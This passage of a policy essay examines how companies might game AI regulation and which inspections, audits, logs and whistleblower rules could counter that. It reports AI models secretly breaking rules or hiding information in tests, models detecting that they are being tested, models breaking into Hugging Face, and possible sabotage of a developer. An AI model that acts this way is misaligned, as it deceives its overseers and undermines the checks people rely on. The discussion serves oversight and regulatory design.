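Most of these designs use broad words such as "misleading" or "reasonable", so honest companies can't always predict how an official will read them. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) predicted that machines could remove much of this uncertainty. Lawmakers would state a general aim, and a program would turn it into a specific instruction for each situation. Instead of being told to "drive carefully", a driver would see the safe speed for that road in that weather. In AI regulation, a developer could describe its planned deal with Merlin and learn within minutes whether it counted as circumvention.

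This would help Kale's Bakery, which wants to adapt a chatbot and has no lawyer, far more than it would help a company with a large legal department. It would also reduce the backlog of cases that human experts can't keep up with. However, Kestrel could use the same service to search for a split that passes. Suppose the AI judge wrongly approves one in every 200 variations of a bad scheme, independently of the others. Kestrel would have about a 2.5% chance of getting one approved in five attempts, and about a 92% chance in 500. It would only need to vary the ownership, dates and contracts, which another AI could do overnight.

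Rhodes's search for the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which often differed by only a few words, was a small example of this. When a known model applies a standard in a fixed way, the standard becomes a rule again, though a very long and unwritten one. The model may be easier to game than a human judge, who would remember hundreds of earlier attempts and become suspicious.

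The regulator could keep its model secret or change it often, but honest companies would then lose the predictability that justified using it. Limiting the number of questions is a better compromise. Each company would identify itself, describe a real plan and receive an answer that binds the regulator only if the description was complete. Officials could read the log, where 40 questions about slightly different versions of the same deal would reveal that a company was looking for a loophole. Kestrel might still train its own imitation of the regulator's model on published decisions and test plans on it privately. People would therefore have to keep the power to overrule an approval, at least where a mistake could be very dangerous.

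AI oversight adds an unusual conflict of interest. The regulator would probably want one of the best available models as its judge, but the companies it regulates make those models. The judge's developer would know its weak spots better than anyone.

### AI that refuses to help

Lawmakers could also regulate the AI that drafts the schemes. LawAI defines law-following AI as AI agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, and proposes requiring them for some uses. Such an agent would not forge Kestrel's test results or lie on its certificate, but it would probably help set up Merlin, because the split is legal under the bare threshold.

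An anti-circumvention clause would make it illegal to split a training run to avoid the threshold, so such an agent should refuse to arrange the split. The clause would then work while the deal was being drafted, before any official had heard of Merlin. But it only helps if the agent can tell what the deal is for. Kestrel could ask one agent for a sale contract, another for a shareholder agreement and a third for a licence, and each request would look ordinary.

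Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published for consultation on 14 September 2026, goes further in one respect. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model in the airline test described earlier would have had to tell the customer that it could not change the flight. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief called the draft a constitution of sorts for future models.

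Under the code described in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), models must stay within the bounds that operators set, may not widen their own goals, and must show their reasoning. Any other AI they give work to must follow limits at least as strict, which would stop a model from handing the improper part of a job to an AI that would do it. Users and operators cannot override the code's red lines, such as its bans on helping with cyberattacks and on deceiving people to escape human oversight.

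These duties mainly protect Microsoft and its customers from a model that exceeds its instructions. Kestrel, however, would be the operator and would want the scheme, so the draft would restrain it only if "the rules" include the regulator's rules and their purpose, as well as the model's instructions. A broad reading also has a drawback, because a model that refused every workaround would refuse to help a parent bring a child's motorised wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles.

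There is no evidence yet on how well Microsoft's clause works, because the company had not used the draft in training when it published it. A revised version is meant to guide models from 2027. The closest evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers taught OpenAI models written principles against deception and had them reason about these before acting. OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules or hid information in 13% of test cases before this training and 0.4% after it. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this explained part of the improvement.

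Results can also vary greatly between models, as Vaid's experiments on cheating showed. Vaid's agents had a clear instruction to follow. Loopholes are harder to refuse, because the model must first detect that a lawful plan defeats the rule's purpose. Liu and colleagues' model failed to detect this in most of its own plans.

Even reliable training would constrain only the models that receive it. A company could take an open model, like the one Liu and colleagues used, and retrain it to remove its refusals. This would be especially easy for Kestrel, whose business is training models.

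## Inspection and testing that the company does not control

Kestrel could retrain a model that refused to help it, but it would have much less influence over an outside inspector. Many of the schemes described so far worked because the company chose the evidence, the timing or the examiner. Lehman knew when investors would see its balance sheet, and Enron hired the firm that checked its accounts. A company that cannot make these choices has fewer ways to game the result, however well its AI drafts documents.

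### A simulation of shaded reports

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports its performance on one measure to an auditor in each of twelve rounds. The measure could be the share of complaints that a platform resolves within a day, where a higher number looks better. The true rate changes slightly at random between rounds, and the auditor learns it exactly in any round it checks. The simulated company distorts its reports in one of five ways.

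| Method | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Drift | Adds 0.05 to the true rate in every round |
| Cherry-picking | Makes five estimates and reports the highest |
| Delay | Reports the rate from two rounds earlier |
| Attrition | When the true rate is below 0.40, adds 0.05 and uses 100 cases instead of 1,000 |
| Off-audit drift | Adds 0.05 only in rounds when it expects no audit |

The auditor follows one of five policies. Under the first three, it checks a single round, every third round, or four rounds drawn at random, and the company knows the dates in advance. Under the fourth, an evidence floor, the auditor checks every third round and also flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth, escalation, it plans two checks but checks every later round if it sees a gap above 0.04.

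The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor flagged a report, across 30 runs. The attrition runs started with a true rate of 0.30 and the others with 0.50.

| | One check | Every third round | Random, dates known | Evidence floor | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-picking | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
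| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Off-audit drift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Every policy caught simple drift. Escalation caught it later than most, but then left four rounds unchecked instead of eight, which halved the unchecked false reporting. No policy caught off-audit drift, because the company reported honestly whenever the auditor looked, so the auditor never saw a reason to escalate.

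Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates secret. A company that added 0.05 every time lasted 1.3 rounds on average. Another, which guessed four dates and reported honestly only on those, lasted 2.1 rounds. The auditor caught both companies in all 30 runs. The guessing company could escape only if all four audits fell on its four chosen dates, which would happen about once in 495 attempts.

Secret dates are much less effective against a single lie. If a company falsifies one of its twelve reports and the auditor checks four at random, the company has a two in three chance of escaping detection. A developer might need only one false report, just before it releases a dangerous model, so regulators should also check the reports that matter most.

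### Why a small sample hides a false report

Attrition succeeded even when the auditor checked the right rounds. The auditor flags a report only if its distance from the true rate exceeds a margin for chance:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the reported rate and *n* is the number of cases used to calculate it. The rate from an honestly drawn sample should fall within this margin of the true rate about 95% of the time.

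If the true rate is 0.30 and the company reports 0.35, the gap is 0.05. With 1,000 cases the margin is about 0.03, so the auditor flags the report. With 100 cases the margin is about 0.09, so the report passes. The auditor knows the true rate, but it can't rule out that a small, honest sample gave 0.35 by chance.

An evidence floor of 500 cases solves this problem. The margin at 500 is about 0.04, and any sample of at least 350 would have exposed the false report. But the floor also flags an honest company that has only 300 cases to report. A dishonest company might meet the floor with 500 hand-picked cases, so the auditor should draw the sample itself.

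Escalation came close to catching attrition. The first audit showed a gap of 0.05, so the auditor checked every later round, for eight audits in total, but each report fell within its own margin. Combining the eight reports would have given the auditor 800 cases and a margin of about 0.03, and could have shown that the company was wrong in the same direction every time. Burnat and Davidson did not test this.

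Stricter auditing also flags more honest companies. When the simulated company was honest but its samples varied by chance, the auditor wrongly flagged about 5% of the reports it checked. Over four audits, it falsely accused between a sixth and a fifth of honest companies at least once. A higher standard of proof cut that share to 6.5% or less, but in the periodic audits, detecting cherry-picking then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7.

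All of these data are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the lie and the tenfold cut in the sample so that the trick would work. Their simulated companies don't weigh profits against penalties or change their approach after the auditor catches them. The results therefore show which tricks get past which checks, but not how often real companies use them. The simulation also gives the auditor the true rate, which a real auditor would need access to the company's systems to find.

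### Cars on real roads

Europe's diesel cars provide evidence of what happens when regulators add a road test to a laboratory test, as the EU did in 2017. ICCT's *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (2018) measured the exhaust of passing cars with roadside instruments. It found that when the laboratory test was the only one, diesels' nitrogen oxide emissions on the road hardly fell between the Euro 2 standard of the 1990s and Euro 5, although the legal limits became much tighter.

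The JRC, the European Commission's research service, reports that cars approved with the road test emit substantially less nitrogen oxide. TU Dresden (2025) reached a similar conclusion from roadside measurements across Europe between 2013 and 2023, and credits the road test with finally making diesel emissions meet the requirements. Fines and public anger may also have encouraged manufacturers to build cleaner cars, so the road test is probably not the only cause.

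T&E (2018), a campaign group, was less satisfied, finding that many new models were still not clean in everyday driving. Roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow showed that emissions fell by about 60% under the new standard, but most of the newer diesels still exceeded the limit. The road test made gaming harder but still possible, since it has its own rules on matters such as speed and temperature. At first it also allowed diesels to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

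Manufacturers have even less control over roadside measurements than over an official road test, because they don't choose the car, the driver or the day. The closest equivalent in AI would be a random sample of what a model does for ordinary users.

### Surprise tests and resident inspectors

A regulator can open an ordinary account and test a public AI model without warning the company. The company might try to identify officials' accounts, as Uber did with its Greyball software, so the regulator would need accounts that nobody could trace to it. This method doesn't work for models that a company uses only internally.

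For those models, officials need legal powers like the EU's. But under the AI Act, a request for access to a model has to give reasons and set a deadline, so the company has time to prepare.

Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping inspectors on site. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants, where they can walk around and watch work as it happens. The commission moves them after no more than seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

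Inspectors stationed at a site may still not look at the evidence there. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The owner later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the regulator.

AI companies have no resident inspectors yet. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise the AI Office on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models. Placing two inspectors at each of 15 companies would take 30 people, nearly as many as the EU's whole evaluation unit had in August. Companies could pay for the inspectors through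 fees. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its new AI law.

### Outside auditors in 2026

Most proposals rely on private auditors instead of officials. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to non-public information, such as a model's internals, its training process, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in the idea, but they are frank about how far current practice falls short.

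According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had the same access as ordinary users and depended on companies' goodwill, and sometimes on their money. Developers could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether it was published. Their paper describes four levels of assurance. The best current work, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, reaches the first. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to reach that level.

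Illinois became the first American state to require such audits when its governor signed a law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that large developers must be independently audited every year from January 2028. The auditor needs proven expertise in the safety of these models, and must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe each failure to comply. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor must receive the access it reasonably needs.

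But the auditor is partly checking whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so an honest, skilled auditor could approve a company that had promised very little. Martino Lena describes a related gap in Europe, where companies don't have to disclose important judgements as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices, which would let officials see them without dictating them.

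Other American plans are less advanced. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new California laws that will set standards for auditors and allow only those on a state register to offer AI audits. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits nationwide, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

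The commitment with the nearest deadline is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep the promise just by signing a contract.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

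In Illinois, the developer pays the auditor. McDermott notes that the payment cannot depend on the results, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

An experiment in India suggests that this problem can be solved. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that under the usual system the auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people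 repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI system is safe, and a second auditor can repeat the measurement. A state could still copy the method for AI by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself, but with only a handful of qualified firms and perhaps a dozen developers, auditors and clients would soon get to know each other.

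Public inspectors can also become too trusting. Brundage and colleagues cite the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against leaving too much certification to the manufacturer. They recommend a public body that audits the auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

### Raw records instead of summaries

Even an independent auditor can do little with evidence that the company has already arranged. In an earlier example, a company ran ten tests for help with chemical weapons and left two failures out of its report. If its software had logged each test as it began, an auditor who read the log would have found all ten, whatever the company called them afterwards. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

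A company could alter its logs later, and AI would make a consistent forgery easy to produce. To guard against this, the company could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the whole file. The code does not reveal the log's contents, but changing a single entry would change the code. This protects existing entries but can't reveal a test that the company ran on a computer outside the logging system.

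A random sample of a popular model's logs may be enough for an audit, since the full logs are too long for anyone to read. If the model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case. The auditor has to draw the sample, because the company could leave out every bad conversation. Users' privacy is a serious objection, so software would probably have to remove names and other personal details before anyone read the logs.

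### Employees who speak up

Employees may know what the records leave out. In June 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president at Lehman, told the bank's auditor about Repo 105 and put the amount at $50 billion. Valukas found that the auditor met the board's audit committee the next day and did not mention what Lee had said. Lee gave this warning three months before the bank collapsed, but the people he told didn't act on it, so employees also need a safe way to contact the regulator.

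The Illinois General Assembly's new law, *SB0315*, bars developers from punishing a covered employee for telling state or federal authorities about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

These protections don't cover creative compliance well. An employee who reported Kestrel's split training run, for example, couldn't point to a breach and might struggle to show a specific danger. Lawmakers could solve this by also protecting employees who report, in good faith, an arrangement that defeats the purpose of a safety rule.

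### Incidents and paid attackers

Accidents produce evidence the company did not select. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could report the incident as well as OpenAI. Illinois also makes it harder to delay a report. Levi and colleagues say that its 72-hour deadline starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, even if it has not decided how to classify the event.

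The public will learn little from these reports. They are exempt from Illinois's freedom of information law, and the state will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2029. An insurer or customer who wants to compare two developers will need another source.

Regulators can also pay people to find failures before they cause harm. Software companies already hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and many offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a security flaw. Testers who are paid for each flaw gain nothing by declaring the product safe. Brundage and colleagues value this kind of testing because testers combine small weaknesses into a serious one and look for failures that nobody put on a checklist.

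The company can still game a bounty programme if the company decides what it covers and which flaws to pay for. It could exclude its least safe feature or classify a serious flaw as minor. An independent judge would prevent some of this, but would need a way to handle large numbers of plausible but mistaken reports that people write with AI.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that inspectors could leak valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, penetration testers and possible buyers. An AI company could let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

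The risk of theft is harder to dismiss, because a stolen copy of a model's weights could be dangerous. Auditors can reduce this risk by running their tests on the company's computers instead of taking a copy, but then they have to trust the company to give them the right model. Fingerprints could help here too, if the company had to register one for each model it used.

Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. In Illinois, the developer publishes a redacted version of its audit report, and the public has no right to see any full copy that the state holds. A developer could remove a damaging finding and call it a security risk. An official could catch this by comparing the two versions, if the state received the full report.

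### Checks on a model that recognises tests

Even if an inspection surprises the company, the model may detect that a task looks like a test, whether independent auditors or the company's own staff run it. Auditors can check for this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, as researchers did with laboratory and roadside measurements of cars. If a model gave dangerous help in none of 10,000 test conversations but in 30 of 10,000 real ones, the auditor would know that the tests were a poor guide.

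This comparison depends on real use, so it can't replace testing before release. It also works best for failures that are fairly common. If a model would try to sabotage its developer only once in ten million tasks, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain no attempt. An auditor would then have to rely on other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model and what sabotage the model could carry out.
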